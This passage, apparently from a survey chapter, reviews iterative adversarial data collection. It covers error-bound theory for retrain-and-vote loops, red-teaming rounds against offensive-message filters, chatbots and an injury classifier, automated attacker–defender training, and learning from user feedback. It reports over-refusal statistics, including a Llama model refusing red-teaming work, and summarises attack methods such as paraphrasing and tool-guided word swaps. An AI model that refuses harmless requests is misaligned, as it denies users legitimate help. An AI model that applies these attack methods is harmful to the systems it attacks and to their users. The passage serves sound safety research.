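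### A simplified loop

The theory starts with a target distribution, meaning all the examples that matter and how common each one is. Every example has one correct label, and a perfect model exists. Each round then has three steps:

1. The learner, which stands for the whole process of building a model, produces a model with an error of at most ε on the current dataset. The mistakes can fall anywhere.
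2. People find all the target examples that this model gets wrong and return them in their natural proportions.
3. The next dataset mixes the original data and the error set of every model so far, in equal parts.

At the end, all the models vote on each example, and the majority decides the answer. The theory treats every dataset as unlimited, so a model never fails for lack of examples.

If ε is 1%, the first model gets 99% of its data right. The loop is supposed to push the error far below 1%, because the remaining 1% may contain the cases that matter most in use.

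If the learner is perfect (ε = 0), each new model trains on all the earlier mistakes and repeats none of them. No example can then fool two models, so a majority vote of three models is always right. Real learners still make some errors, and these may fall on the examples that people have just collected.

### The gain from three rounds

Suppose the original data matches the target. The first model gets at most a fraction ε of the target wrong. Half of the second dataset is original data and half is the first model's errors. The second model's error on this dataset is at most ε, so its error on either half is at most 2ε, even if all its mistakes fall there. It therefore repeats at most a fraction 2ε of the first model's errors. The third dataset has three equal parts, so by the same reasoning the third model's error on any one part is at most 3ε.

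Multiplying these limits shows how much of the target any two models can both get wrong.

| Models | Errors of the earlier model | Share that the later model repeats | Overlap | Overlap if ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | ε | 2ε | 2ε² | 0.02% |
| 1 and 3 | ε | 3ε | 3ε² | 0.03% |
| 2 and 3 | 2ε | 3ε | 6ε² | 0.06% |

A majority vote of three models is wrong only where at least two of them are wrong, so its error is at most 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε². For ε = 1%, this bound is 0.11%, about a ninth of the first model's error.

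This guarantee applies to the vote, not to the newest model alone. The third model could be wrong on up to 3% of the target, because all its mistakes could fall on the original data. Developers who retrain and release a single model, as in most of the loops described so far, do not get the 0.11% guarantee.

The bound is also useless for weak models, since 11ε² is smaller than ε only when ε is below about 9%. It becomes looser if the original data differs from the target. Shirali and colleagues measure that difference by how much more often two models can disagree on one distribution than on the other, and add 8ε times this distance to the bound. With ε at 1% and a distance of 5%, the bound rises from 0.11% to 0.51%.

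### How a blind spot survives every round

The negative result is a lower bound. For any number of rounds of three or more, there is a target distribution and a possible run of the loop in which the vote's error never falls below ε²/8. If ε is 1%, this bound is 0.00125%, or one example in 80,000.

The proof constructs a small blind spot, a set of examples that all the models get wrong. With ε at 1%, each model is wrong on 0.25% of the target, and one in 200 of those errors falls in the blind spot. People find the blind spot when they collect the first model's errors, but it supplies only 0.5% of the examples. The second model can get those wrong again, correct the rest and make new mistakes elsewhere, because the theory allows an error of up to 1% on the collected examples. The same thing can happen in the next round, and voting doesn't help because every model gives the same wrong answer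 in the blind spot.

After 200 rounds, this construction has no new mistakes left, and later models start to get examples wrong that earlier models had learned. The dataset now contains at least 200 error sets, so at least one of them makes up no more than 0.5% of the data. A new model can get that entire set wrong and still have an error below 1%. Giving some error sets more weight does not remove the problem, because the others then get less, and the theorem holds for every choice of weights.

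The two bounds are 0.11% and 0.00125%, so later rounds could still cut the error by a factor of up to 88, though the theory doesn't guarantee that they will. "Three rounds are enough" is therefore true only in the sense that both bounds shrink with the square of ε.

An accurate learner also forgets slowly. In the short loops of Adversarial NLI and the hate speech project, later rounds did little or no harm to scores on the earlier tests. Forgetting is not always harmful, either. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) reports that it occurs throughout deep learning and that, in the settings tested, models learned most efficiently with an intermediate amount of it.

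### Mislabelled examples

So far every example has had a correct label. Shirali and colleagues also consider what happens when a small share of the labels are random, for instance because people can't agree on them.

Suppose 5% of the items have random labels, with two labels to choose from, and ε is 1%. Any model will disagree with about half of the random labels, so it will appear wrong on 2.5% of all items. Its real mistakes on the other items make up at most 1% of the total. Collecting every apparent error therefore gives a set that is at least 71% noise (2.5 out of 3.5). The next dataset is half original data and half collected errors, so its share of noise rises from 5% to at least 38%. The same calculation gives at least 40% for the third dataset.

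As the model improves, noise makes up a larger proportion of its apparent errors. If its real mistakes fell to 0.1% of all items, 96% of the apparent errors would be noise. The theorem guarantees that noise will remain a substantial share of the data for a number of rounds proportional to the ratio of the noise rate to ε, and that ratio is five in this example. Models trained on such data may do badly on ordinary examples because so much of the data contains nothing they could learn.

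Verification reduces this noise, though the theorem doesn't include it. Verifiers will usually reject a label if the writer has simply made a mistake, but they help less on items that have no clear answer. Suppose verifiers choose at random on those items and always confirm the model's real mistakes. Under a rule like the one for Adversarial NLI, where two people check a label and a third breaks ties, a random label between two options still passes half the time. The share of noise among the first errors would fall only from 71% to 56%. Requiring three verifiers to all agree with the writer would reduce it to 24%, but in practice that would also throw out some real errors on items that people find hard.

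Adversarial NLI fits this account, since its verifiers confirmed a smaller share of the apparent errors once the models had improved. The verifiers discarded much of the noise, so it mostly just wasted work. A loop that trains on unchecked user complaints has no step that filters out such noise.

Noise matters less when researchers only want to rank models. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, which describes work from Hardt's group, reports that collecting a single noisy label per item is best for that purpose. A random label in a fixed test affects all the models in much the same way, but in an adversarial loop, the search for errors picks out the random labels and puts them in the training data.

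### Loops inside a loop

Shirali and colleagues then found a design that could do better, which runs the three-round loop three times. The first loop produces three models and combines their predictions by vote. People look for errors in the combined predictions, and the organizers mix those errors with the original data to start a second loop. The third loop starts from the original data and the errors of both earlier votes. A final vote combines the results of the three loops, so the design needs nine models.

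The first vote errs on at most 11ε² of the target and the second on at most 26ε². The second vote repeats at most 9ε of the first vote's errors, and the third repeats at most 12ε of the errors of either. Adding up the overlaps as before gives

9ε × 11ε² + 12ε × 11ε² + 12ε × 26ε² = 543ε³.

There is again a matching lower bound, ε³/2, so the error is not guaranteed to fall to the order of ε⁴, the square of the earlier result.

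| ε | Limit for one loop of three (11ε²) | Limit for the nested design (543ε³) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.75% | 6.8% |
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.054% |
| 0.1% | 0.0011% | 0.000054% |

Because the constant is large, the nested design has the better guarantee only when ε is below about 2%. At 1%, it halves the limit but needs three times as many models. The loops also have to run one after another, because separate teams working at the same time would probably find the same weaknesses in each. A third level would take 27 models, more than in the longest published experiment with human writers, and people would have to attack a combination of models, which is slower and more expensive to run.

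Another option in the paper uses boosting, a standard technique that adds models one at a time, each focusing on what the combination so far gets wrong. In theory, its error shrinks exponentially, and with ε at 1% it would be below 0.01% after 20 rounds. But each round requires examples in exact proportions that depend on how wrong the current combination is on every possible input. Nobody can calculate those proportions for all possible sentences, let alone get crowd workers to write examples that match them. So the error floor of ε²/8 comes from how these loops collect and mix data, but the known ways to avoid it are impractical.

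### Simulations without people

A worst case might never occur in practice, so Shirali and colleagues simulated the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories, and on 50,000 examples from SNLI. They trained a small model on each dataset and kept only the examples it got right, so a model of the same design could in principle get all of them right. They then trained a new model, gave its mistakes more weight, and repeated the process, using the known labels instead of human annotators.

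In 100 runs on CIFAR-10 and 50 on SNLI, the average error of the majority vote levelled off above zero. The SNLI results fluctuated more from round to round. The CIFAR-10 runs lasted 25 rounds, and the spread between them stayed about the same throughout.

This plateau alone is weak evidence for the theory. The models had only 40,000 and 120,000 parameters, and ordinary training difficulties could have kept them from a perfect score. The researchers also didn't compare them with the same number of models trained without extra weight on the mistakes. To look for the mechanism, they measured the extent to which errors shared by pairs of models were also errors of the vote, as they are in the blind-spot construction.

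| | CIFAR-10 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Round of the early measurement | 4 | 6 |
| Correlation of shared blind spots with final error | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Correlation of the vote's early error with final error | 0.18 | −0.27 |

Runs that resembled the construction early on ended with more errors, while the vote's error at the same point gave almost no reliable indication of the final error. This supports the theory better than the plateau does. But the simulation only reweighted a fixed set of examples, so it leaves out an important part of a real loop, in which human writers keep inventing new ones.

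### Why 20 rounds of improvement are possible

The retrained-model arm in the experiment by Wallace and colleagues kept improving long after round three. This does not contradict the theorem, which proves only that a bad run is possible. A bad run also requires a learner whose mistakes fall where they do the most harm the rules permit. Shirali and colleagues fairly argue that assuming ideal annotators makes their negative results stronger, but their assumption about the learner is pessimistic.

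The theory also assumes that ε stays fixed throughout the process. In the experiment, RoBERTa had few examples about the ten passages at first, and each round added more. The extra data could make the learner more accurate. The theory excludes this effect because it treats every dataset as unlimited. Halving ε cuts both ε² bounds to a quarter, so a better model or more training data can easily outweigh the effects of the loop's design.

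The theorem's bounds are loose at the error rates in this experiment. The final model was wrong on 15.6% of the expert test. If we use that as a rough stand-in for ε, the three-round guarantee would allow an error of 27%, which is more than the model's measured error, and the lower bound would be 0.3%. The model's error was still far above that lower bound when progress slowed, so the model's limited ability, or the writers running out of ideas, is a more likely cause than the blind spot in the proof. The team also tested a single retrained model, while the theorem is about votes.

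The theory gives organizers a reason not to count on indefinite gains, but not a reason to stop a real project after three rounds. It also suggests watching whether successive models keep making the same few mistakes and whether the collected errors are increasingly disputed.

### A learner that doesn't forget

Later work with different assumptions gets different limits. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which a developer releases a model, receives one example that it gets wrong, and releases a new model. The developer may use every earlier example without the error allowance ε, so new models need not forget those examples.

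How long this takes depends on which errors people report. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 items is dangerous and each model flags one item. A wrong model makes two mistakes, flagging a safe item and missing the dangerous one. If users report only the false alarm, the developer may need 999 rounds to find the dangerous item. If users report one of the two mistakes at random, the developer will release at most two wrong models on average before learning which item is dangerous.

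Braverman and colleagues prove a general version for what they call symmetric feedback, in which the same example would be chosen if the model and the truth swapped places. The expected number of rounds is then proportional to the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when it predicts labels one at a time. The earlier *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (2023) studied random errors and also found that, with infinitely many possible answers, no single limit covers every target. Real users' feedback is unlikely to be symmetric, because people notice a wrong answer much more easily than an omission.

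The 2026 paper also covers users who flag an error without supplying the right answer. With two possible labels, this makes no difference because the other label must be correct. With k labels, the limit grows by a factor of about k log k. An assistant that writes free text has very many possible answers, so in the worst case a correction is far more useful than a thumbs-down.

### Rare failures and targeted data

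Returns can diminish without any forgetting at all, simply because the remaining failures are rare. Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, imagine a system with M separate failures. One situation comes up at random in each round, and if the system fails, its developers fix that failure with probability p. On average, they need

(M / p) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M)

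rounds to fix everything. With 1,000 failures and p = 0.8, this is about 9,400 rounds. The first 500 fixes take about 870 rounds, while the last one alone takes 1,250.

Chang and colleagues recommend fixing groups of related failures together. They describe a self-driving system that had a fatal crash involving a parked fire engine in 2023 and a potentially fatal one involving a parked school bus in 2025. They infer that its developers had fixed the fire-engine case too narrowly. If the 1,000 failures fall into 50 groups and an attempt to fix a whole group works only 40% of the time, the expected total drops to about 560 rounds. This calculation assumes that one fix can cover every case in a group, and finding such groups is the hard part.

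An experiment in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (November 2026) supports using failures to decide what data to add. The researchers retrained a driving model on generated data. Its score reached 0.751 when they updated the mix of data after each round to match the model's latest failures, but levelled off at about 0.69 with a uniform or random mix. A mix based on an old record of failures also helped, but less. Splitting the training into rounds made no difference by itself, since a uniform mix gave 0.691 over several rounds and 0.695 in a single stage. The benefit came from the feedback between rounds, which matches the advantage of the retrained-model arm over the fixed-model arm in the 20-round experiment.

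### When models write the data

In some newer loops, the model produces the training examples and people or programs only select the good ones. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses this for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. Selection improves the model at first, but over many rounds the model settles at what the paper calls the "knowledge center" of the verifier, the person or program that selects the examples. If the verifier is biased, the model ends up with the same bias. In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, a model retrained for 40 rounds with selection produced clearer and more realistic digits than one retrained without it, whose output degraded severely.

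The size of each round matters too. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that a model's performance rose and then fell when it trained on the same number of selected answers in every round. When the rounds grew over time, performance changed more smoothly and generally rose, though very long training still caused some decline.

*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) found substantial gains over five generations of a language model, each trained on selected solutions from earlier generations. The paper also shows that such selection acts as a hidden reward. When users do the selecting, by keeping or sharing outputs, developers may be training the next model towards a goal they never chose and cannot easily control.

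## Making dialogue safer by collecting attacks and retraining

Small remaining errors matter more when the goal is safety, because hostile users look for them. Microsoft retired its Tay chatbot within a day of launch, after people provoked it into posting racist and sexist tweets. Several teams have since had people or programs attack a model, then retrained it on the attacks that worked. These rounds make models harder to attack, but they can also make a model reject harmless messages, which a test made only of attacks won't reveal.

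### Three rounds against a filter for offensive messages

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, trained a classifier to label messages as safe or offensive, then asked crowd workers to write offensive messages that it would label safe. A message counted as offensive if it would be out of place in a friendly chat with someone the writer had just met online. They borrowed the idea from the "build it, break it" contests and added a "fix it" step, in which they retrained the classifier and had the workers try to fool it again.

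The first model was BERT, fine-tuned on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, about a tenth of them offensive. Workers could earn up to five points per session and had two tries at each point. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original model and the newest one. The team collected 1,000 successful attacks in each of three rounds. For every attack, they added nine harmless messages from ordinary small talk. In a control arm, workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a model.

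Workers' average score fell from 4.56 points in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The software ran both models on every message. In round 3, 83% of messages fooled the original model, up from 74% in round 1, but only 19% fooled the retrained one. The writers had become better at fooling the original model, so tiredness or boredom can't explain their lower scores. At these rates, 1,000 successful attacks took about 1,350 messages in round 1 and 5,500 in round 3. Adversarial NLI did not include such a comparison of the original and retrained models on the same messages.

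The attacks also became subtler. Profanity appeared in 18.2% of the control messages but only 1.2% of the round 3 attacks, while the word "not" appeared in 2.8% of the control messages and 9.8% of the round 3 attacks. In hand-checked samples, first-round attacks relied on figurative language and world knowledge more often than control messages did.

The table gives F1 scores for detecting offensive messages, with precision and recall counted over whole messages instead of words. As in Adversarial NLI, the zeros result from how the test sets were built.

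| Test | Original model | + ordinary data (3,000) | + round 1 attacks | + round 2 | + round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 |
| Round 1 attacks | 0 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Round 2 attacks | 0 | 31.8 | 0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Round 3 attacks | 0 | 13.7 | 32.1 | 0 | 59.9 |

With equal amounts of new data, the model trained on attacks did much better against attacks than the control model and about four points worse on ordinary offensive messages. The third round's data did not improve the score on either earlier round's attacks. Each of these tests has only 100 offensive messages, though, so small differences mean little. Retraining also seems to have made the model worse at catching some attacks. All 100 attacks in the round 3 test had got past the round 2 model, but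 the round 1 model caught 22 of them.

The Wikipedia scores hide a larger change. The reported precision and recall imply the following numbers for every 1,000 offensive comments.

| | Original model | + ordinary data | + round 1 attacks | + round 2 | + round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive comments caught | 815 | 820 | 843 | 854 | 861 |
| Harmless comments wrongly flagged | 141 | 178 | 230 | 311 | 346 |

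Over three rounds, the model caught 46 more offensive comments but wrongly flagged about 205 more harmless ones. False alarms probably rose because the team asked workers only for offensive messages that the model would miss, and the harmless small talk in the training set hardly resembled an attack. The later hate speech rounds on Dynabench collected both hateful and harmless entries. The team also set each model's cut-off to do well on messages like its new training data, which may have added to the false alarms.

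### Messages that are offensive only in context

Some messages are harmless alone but offensive as a reply. In one example, one person says they love to read and the other answers "reading the menu doesnt count". In a further round, Dinan and colleagues collected another 3,000 attacks by showing workers part of a conversation and asking them to continue it offensively without triggering the original model or the round 3 model.

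Attacking became easier again, and the average score rose from 1.6 to 2.89. The paper also reports that 76.8% of these messages got past both models, which would imply a score of about 4.7. The two figures are inconsistent, but both show that the classifier had a new weakness. The attacks were also shorter, because part of the insult came from the conversation.

The team then retrained the classifier with and without the preceding conversation. When the conversation and the reply were marked as separate segments, adding the conversation raised BERT's F1 from 59.0 to 66.4, averaged over five training runs. Without the marking, the conversation added only 3.7 points. For fastText, a simple classifier that averages word meanings, adding the conversation lowered F1 from 37.1 to 23.6, probably because the model could not tell the reply from what came before.

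### Provoking a chatbot over a whole conversation

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) had workers attack chatbots rather than a filter. Over 14-turn conversations, the workers tried to provoke unsafe replies and marked each reply as safe or unsafe. Three other people checked the labels. The bots included Facebook's 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot and versions of it with various safety measures. The resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, has 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and the bots produced a third of those.

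Many workers began by swearing, which existing filters already caught. After new instructions suggested asking open questions about sensitive topics instead, workers wrote fewer offensive messages and drew more unsafe replies from the bots. They also did better later in a conversation, once they had found that bot's weak points. The most successful workers took on more conversations.

The team used the data to retrain a safety classifier, not BlenderBot itself. The classifier checks both the user's message and the bot's draft reply. If it flags either one, the bot changes the subject to a randomly chosen topic.

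| System | Safe replies in hostile conversations | Changes of subject in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot alone | 55.0% | n/a |
| + classifier from Dinan and colleagues | 78.2% | 4.9% |
| + newer classifier, without the new conversations | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| + classifier trained on the new conversations | 94.4% | 0.3% |
| + the same and a filter for sensitive topics | 96.6% | 4.8% |

Here, adding attack data reduced needless interruptions. The training conversations contained 42,049 safe messages as well as 27,225 offensive ones, so the classifier could learn from harmless messages right next to attacks. The earlier filter's training data lacked such messages, which probably explains much of the difference.

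The safer bot was also about as pleasant to talk to as the original. When raters compared pairs of conversations and chose which bot they would rather talk to at length, 47% preferred the bot with the retrained classifier and 53% the original. The difference was not statistically significant.

The 94.4% comes from 180 stored conversations, so ten replies were unsafe. Xu and colleagues drew these conversations from attacks on six earlier systems, including BlenderBot alone and BlenderBot with the classifier that scored 87.2%. This puts both of those versions at a disadvantage, as with the models attacked in Adversarial NLI. Nobody attacked the final system live, so the experiment covers one collection and one retraining, and doesn't show how well the bot would have performed in a second round. The paper's examples of remaining failures involve politely worded questions. For example, when asked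 about its least favorite country, the bot replied that it lived in the United States and hated it there.

The team also trained BlenderBot to change the subject without relying on a separate classifier. The best such version gave safe replies 78.3% of the time.

### Contractors against an injury filter

A bot that fails once in 18 hostile conversations is far too unreliable for settings where a single failure could be catastrophic. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tried to reach a much lower failure rate on a deliberately simple task. Most of them worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

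A language model took three sentences of a fan fiction story and generated the next one. A classifier then rejected any continuation that seemed to introduce an injury to a character. Injuries included illness, death and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. The system failed if the classifier let an injury through.

The team ran three rounds, each with a different kind of attack. In the first, contractors wrote stories with injuries that the classifier missed. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those stories, and the team kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted. In the third, contractors rewrote stories with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements. For each new training set, the team replaced some ordinary examples with attacks, keeping the total at 166,210.

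| | Baseline | + written by hand | + paraphrases | + written with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New training examples | – | 1,492 | 12,514 | 4,904 |
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 ordinary ones | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless continuations rejected | 25.5% | 27.0% | 27.8% | 24.5% |
| Time per successful attack, with the tool | 13 min | | | 26 min |
| Time per successful attack, without it | 20 min | | | 44 min |

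Contractors needed about twice as long to beat the final classifier as to beat the baseline. Time per successful attack is a useful measure for a model that rarely fails, because the ordinary test could hardly distinguish the classifiers. The estimated failure rate of the whole system fell from about one in 33,000 continuations to one in 45,000, but each classifier had only two or three misses, so the difference could easily be chance.

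False alarms didn't increase, for at least two possible reasons. The team chose each classifier's cut-off to preserve the quality of the stories, which limited how many continuations it could reject. The attack data also contained many harmless examples that resembled injuries. Labelers judged that only 46% of the handwritten attacks described an injury, and the rest stayed in the training set as harmless text.

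The classifier still rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. This matters little for a story generator, which can try up to 100 continuations, and raters liked the filtered stories almost as much as unfiltered ones. The result doesn't carry over easily to assistants, because an assistant that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be of little use.

Serious failures also remained. Most of the contractors' later successes were indirect, such as a hint that a character's father had died. But after about an hour with the tool, one researcher found a sentence that got past the filter even though a character plainly dies in it. Attacks that beat the final classifier also worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of its weaknesses had been there from the start and were missed in all three rounds.

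Ziegler and colleagues attribute this partly to the contractors' attacks, which tended to be borderline. The classifier was also small, with 304 million parameters. The team updated it only once during each of the two human rounds, so a contractor could keep reusing a trick that worked, whereas Wallace and colleagues had retrained after every 550 examples.

### Letting a model write the attacks

Redwood's team also tried and failed to train a language model to write the attacks. They had no automatic way to tell whether a sentence described an injury, so they rewarded the model for sentences that two classifiers disagreed on. The model often produced harmless sentences that one classifier wrongly rejected, and its output had little variety.

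Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, used reward models as the judges instead. They started with two copies of LLaMA, a Meta language model with 65 billion parameters, one as attacker and the other as target, and about 1,700 harmful prompts written by people. Each round had four steps:

1. The attacker received prompts that had worked before and wrote similar new ones.
2. The target answered them.
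3. One reward model scored each answer for safety and another for helpfulness.
4. The team trained the attacker on the prompts that had drawn unsafe answers, and the target on its own answers that scored well on both measures.

The table shows the percentage of answers that the safety reward model judged unsafe.

| Prompts | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
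| The team's own test | 31.4 | 15.4 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Anthropic's test | 26.7 | 15.1 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| New prompts from the attacker | – | 29.7 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 10.2 |

The first round produced most of the improvement, and the fourth improved results on the two fixed tests by only 1.1 and 0.4 points. In the second round, the attacker succeeded slightly more often even though the target had become safer on both fixed tests, so the attacker had evidently improved too.

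These figures overstate the gain, because the same reward model selected the training data and graded the result. On the team's own test, human raters judged 17.2% of the original model's answers unsafe and 8.0% of the final model's, a reduction of about 53%, compared with 85% according to the reward model. The rate for Meta's Llama 2-Chat was 4.2%, also from human raters, after more than 350 people had attacked it in 14 batches over several months. Automation therefore achieved much of the improvement with far less human effort, though the two models differ in other ways.

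Ge and colleagues stopped after round 4 because only about one attack in ten still worked, which left too few successful attacks for another round. The human loops ran into a similar shortage. Ge and colleagues suggest bringing in human attackers or other automated methods at that point. But one method they tested, which adds a string of odd-looking text to a harmful request, often succeeded in round 1 and much less often after one retraining. Training on those attacks also did little to make the model safer on naturally worded prompts.

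Later work has extended these rounds. *MTSA* (2025) trains an attacker to plan over several turns of conversation. In each round of *Safin-1.5* (2026), the developers collect successful attacks, then compare sources of attacks and training methods in small trials before choosing the full update. In three rounds reported in *CHASE* (2026), the attacker's raw success rate rose from 51% to 62% and then 76%, while the average convincingness of its successes fell from 4.79 out of 5 to 2.83 and then 2.38. The success rate alone would make it look as if the defender had become less safe, even though the attacks were achieving less.

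### Needless refusals

The simplest way for an assistant to avoid harmful answers is to refuse anything that looks risky, but some of those requests are harmless. Refusing them is called over-refusal, and it corresponds to the false alarms in the Wikipedia test.

Ge and colleagues tried to prevent over-refusal through their choice of training answers. For example, they excluded a curt refusal that scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness. They also stopped adding a safety instruction to the prompts after the first round, because it tended to make the answers overcautious. Even so, the helpfulness score on their own test of ordinary questions was 3% to 4% lower after round 4 than after round 1, though it barely changed on AlpacaEval, a public set of ordinary instructions. Helpfulness scores only partly measure over-refusal, since an answer can become less helpful without being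 a refusal.

*RvB* (2026) comes closer to measuring it directly. In four rounds, an automated red team attacked a system and an automated blue team updated its guardrail, a filter on incoming prompts. The share of attacks that the defense stopped rose from 0% to 45%. Later guardrails did better against attacks from earlier rounds, so there was no sign of forgetting. The guardrail blocked only a small share of harmless prompts throughout.

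This is encouraging, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded in the final round, and a stricter defense might have blocked more harmless prompts. Whether a test detects this overblocking depends on which harmless prompts it includes, since a filter can pass a question about cooking and still block one about how to "kill" a computer process. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) therefore tests its trained defenders on harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones.

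A defender rewarded only for stopping attacks could score perfectly by refusing every request. To prevent this, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (November 2026) mixes harmless requests into the defender's training, for which the defender learns to prefer the original model's answer to a refusal. In each round, the attacker trains twice, each time writing 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. The defender then learns to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answers it gave.

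*GPT-Red* (2026) describes a loop in which the defender can give a safe partial answer when that is more appropriate than refusing. The loop also discards attacks that don't look like plausible user conversations, which should keep the training closer to real use.

Over-refusal can also affect the attacker. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), a single model learns both to attack and to defend. When that model was Llama 3.1, which already tended to refuse too much, it sometimes refused to write the attacks. The defender still became safer, and the problem did not appear with Qwen models.

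## Two early chatbots that learned from their own conversations

Two projects involving Facebook AI Research tested whether a chatbot could improve from ordinary conversations, in which nobody was trying to make it fail. Hancock and colleagues built the first, a "self-feeding" chatbot, in 2019. In the second, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues put chatbots into a fantasy game that 13,188 people played for free (*Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, 2020).

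### Three training tasks

The self-feeding chatbot, which copied the replies of satisfied partners and asked dissatisfied ones for a better answer, trained on three tasks.

The main task was dialogue, choosing the next message in a conversation. Its starting examples came from PersonaChat, a dataset of small talk between pairs of crowd workers. The second task was to estimate the partner's satisfaction. Workers rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 5. The team treated a 1 as dissatisfied and a 3 or more as satisfied, and left out the 2s to keep the two groups distinct. The third task was to predict the feedback a partner would give when asked for a better reply.

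| Task | Source | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Conversations between two people | 131,438 |
| Dialogue | Human replies to the chatbot | 60,000 |
| Satisfaction | Ratings of the chatbot's replies | 1,000 |
| Feedback | Answers to "What should I have said instead?" | 60,000 |

In one conversation, a worker asked the chatbot about the last mistake it had made, and it replied that it had a toothpick business. The worker objected, "that's not what i asked". The chatbot then asked what it could have said, and the worker answered "told me about a recent mistake".

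That answer is useful but would make an odd chat message. In a sample of 200 answers, 53% could be used word for word as replies. The others suggested a wording, described what to talk about or listed several options. Hancock and colleagues did not edit any of the answers. They kept feedback as a separate task but trained one network on both feedback and dialogue, because they expected the two tasks to require much the same understanding of a conversation.

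Dissatisfaction was fairly easy to detect. With 1,000 training examples, the satisfaction model reached a precision and recall of 84% each. The team also tried asking for feedback whenever the chatbot was unsure what to say, but the best version of that method had a precision of only 39%. A chatbot can be unsure because a question has many good answers, so its uncertainty is a less reliable sign of dissatisfaction than a partner writing "what are you talking about?"

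The users were paid crowd workers, although the paper's title refers to learning "after deployment". The team told them to talk as they would to someone they had just met. It took 17,250 conversations to collect the first 40,000 feedback examples. Unpaid users might not have explained the chatbot's mistakes so patiently.

### Gains with more and less starting data

The chatbot replied by ranking existing human messages and sending the top one. Hancock and colleagues tested it with Hits@1/20, the percentage of cases in which the model ranks the real human reply first among 20 candidates. The other 19 come from unrelated conversations, so random guessing scores 5%. The columns below show how many examples of ordinary human conversation the chatbot started with.

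| Added data | 20,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 131,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 36.2 | 39.1 | 44.7 |
| 60,000 human replies | 35.4 | 37.9 | 40.2 | 45.0 |
| 60,000 feedback examples | 37.8 | 40.6 | 42.2 | 45.8 |
| Both | 39.7 | 42.0 | 43.3 | 46.3 |

The new data always helped, but the gain from using both kinds fell from 9.4 points with the least starting data to 1.6 with the most. Suhr and Artzi later found a similar pattern in their card game. An agent that started with a quarter of the usual demonstrations improved from 34.8% to 64.2% in five rounds, while one that started with the full set improved from 70.6% to 81.0% in four.

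Feedback examples also brought smaller gains as more were added. For the chatbot with 20,000 starting examples, the first 20,000 feedback examples added 4.7 points, the next 20,000 added 1.7 and the last 20,000 added 1.1.

On average, 20,000 feedback examples helped about as much as 60,000 replies that the chatbot learned to copy, probably because each feedback example concerned something the chatbot had got wrong. Ordinary conversations between people helped even more. Going from 20,000 to 40,000 of those added 5.9 points, more than 60,000 replies to the chatbot did. The case for learning from users therefore depends on their conversations being cheap, which they were not in this experiment.

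Hits@1/20 also tests an easier task than live conversation, where the chatbot chose from 127,712 messages. When Hancock and colleagues raised the number of candidates to 10,000, the fully trained chatbot put the real reply first only 2.8% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the chatbot trained without the new data. Many of its other choices may have been acceptable, but the test can't measure how many.

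Most of these results come from training once on a finished collection, but one comparison tested retraining during collection. Both versions of the chatbot had 20,000 starting examples and 40,000 feedback examples. All the feedback for the first version concerned the same early chatbot, while for the second, the team retrained the chatbot halfway through collection. The second version scored 37.1% and the first 36.7%, a small difference but unlikely to be chance (p = 0.027). Retraining halfway made no difference for copied replies. The gain with feedback fits the results of the 20-round experiment, since corrections are more useful when they concern mistakes a model still makes.

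The project did not continue for many rounds. Its code was archived in March 2021, according to the project page, ParlAI's *Self-feeding Chatbot*. Researchers have since returned to the idea with much stronger models. Jason Weston, who worked on both early chatbots, also co-wrote *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, in which a model rewrites its poor answers using users' follow-up messages and then trains on the rewrites.

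Researchers still disagree about whether such feedback helps modern models. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that training on it improved scores on MTBench, a set of conversational questions, but not on a harder benchmark. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) attribute part of the disappointing results to how models are tested. They planted errors in good answers and asked two models to revise them, with and without simulated user feedback. The smaller model fixed 77.9% of the errors with feedback and 42.7% without it, while the larger model fixed 95.6% and 86.3%. But when the larger model fixed an error only with feedback, an AI judge preferred the corrected revision just 54.6% of the time. The experiment tested revisions of single answers, so it does not show that training on the feedback would bring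 equally large gains.

### A game with unpaid players

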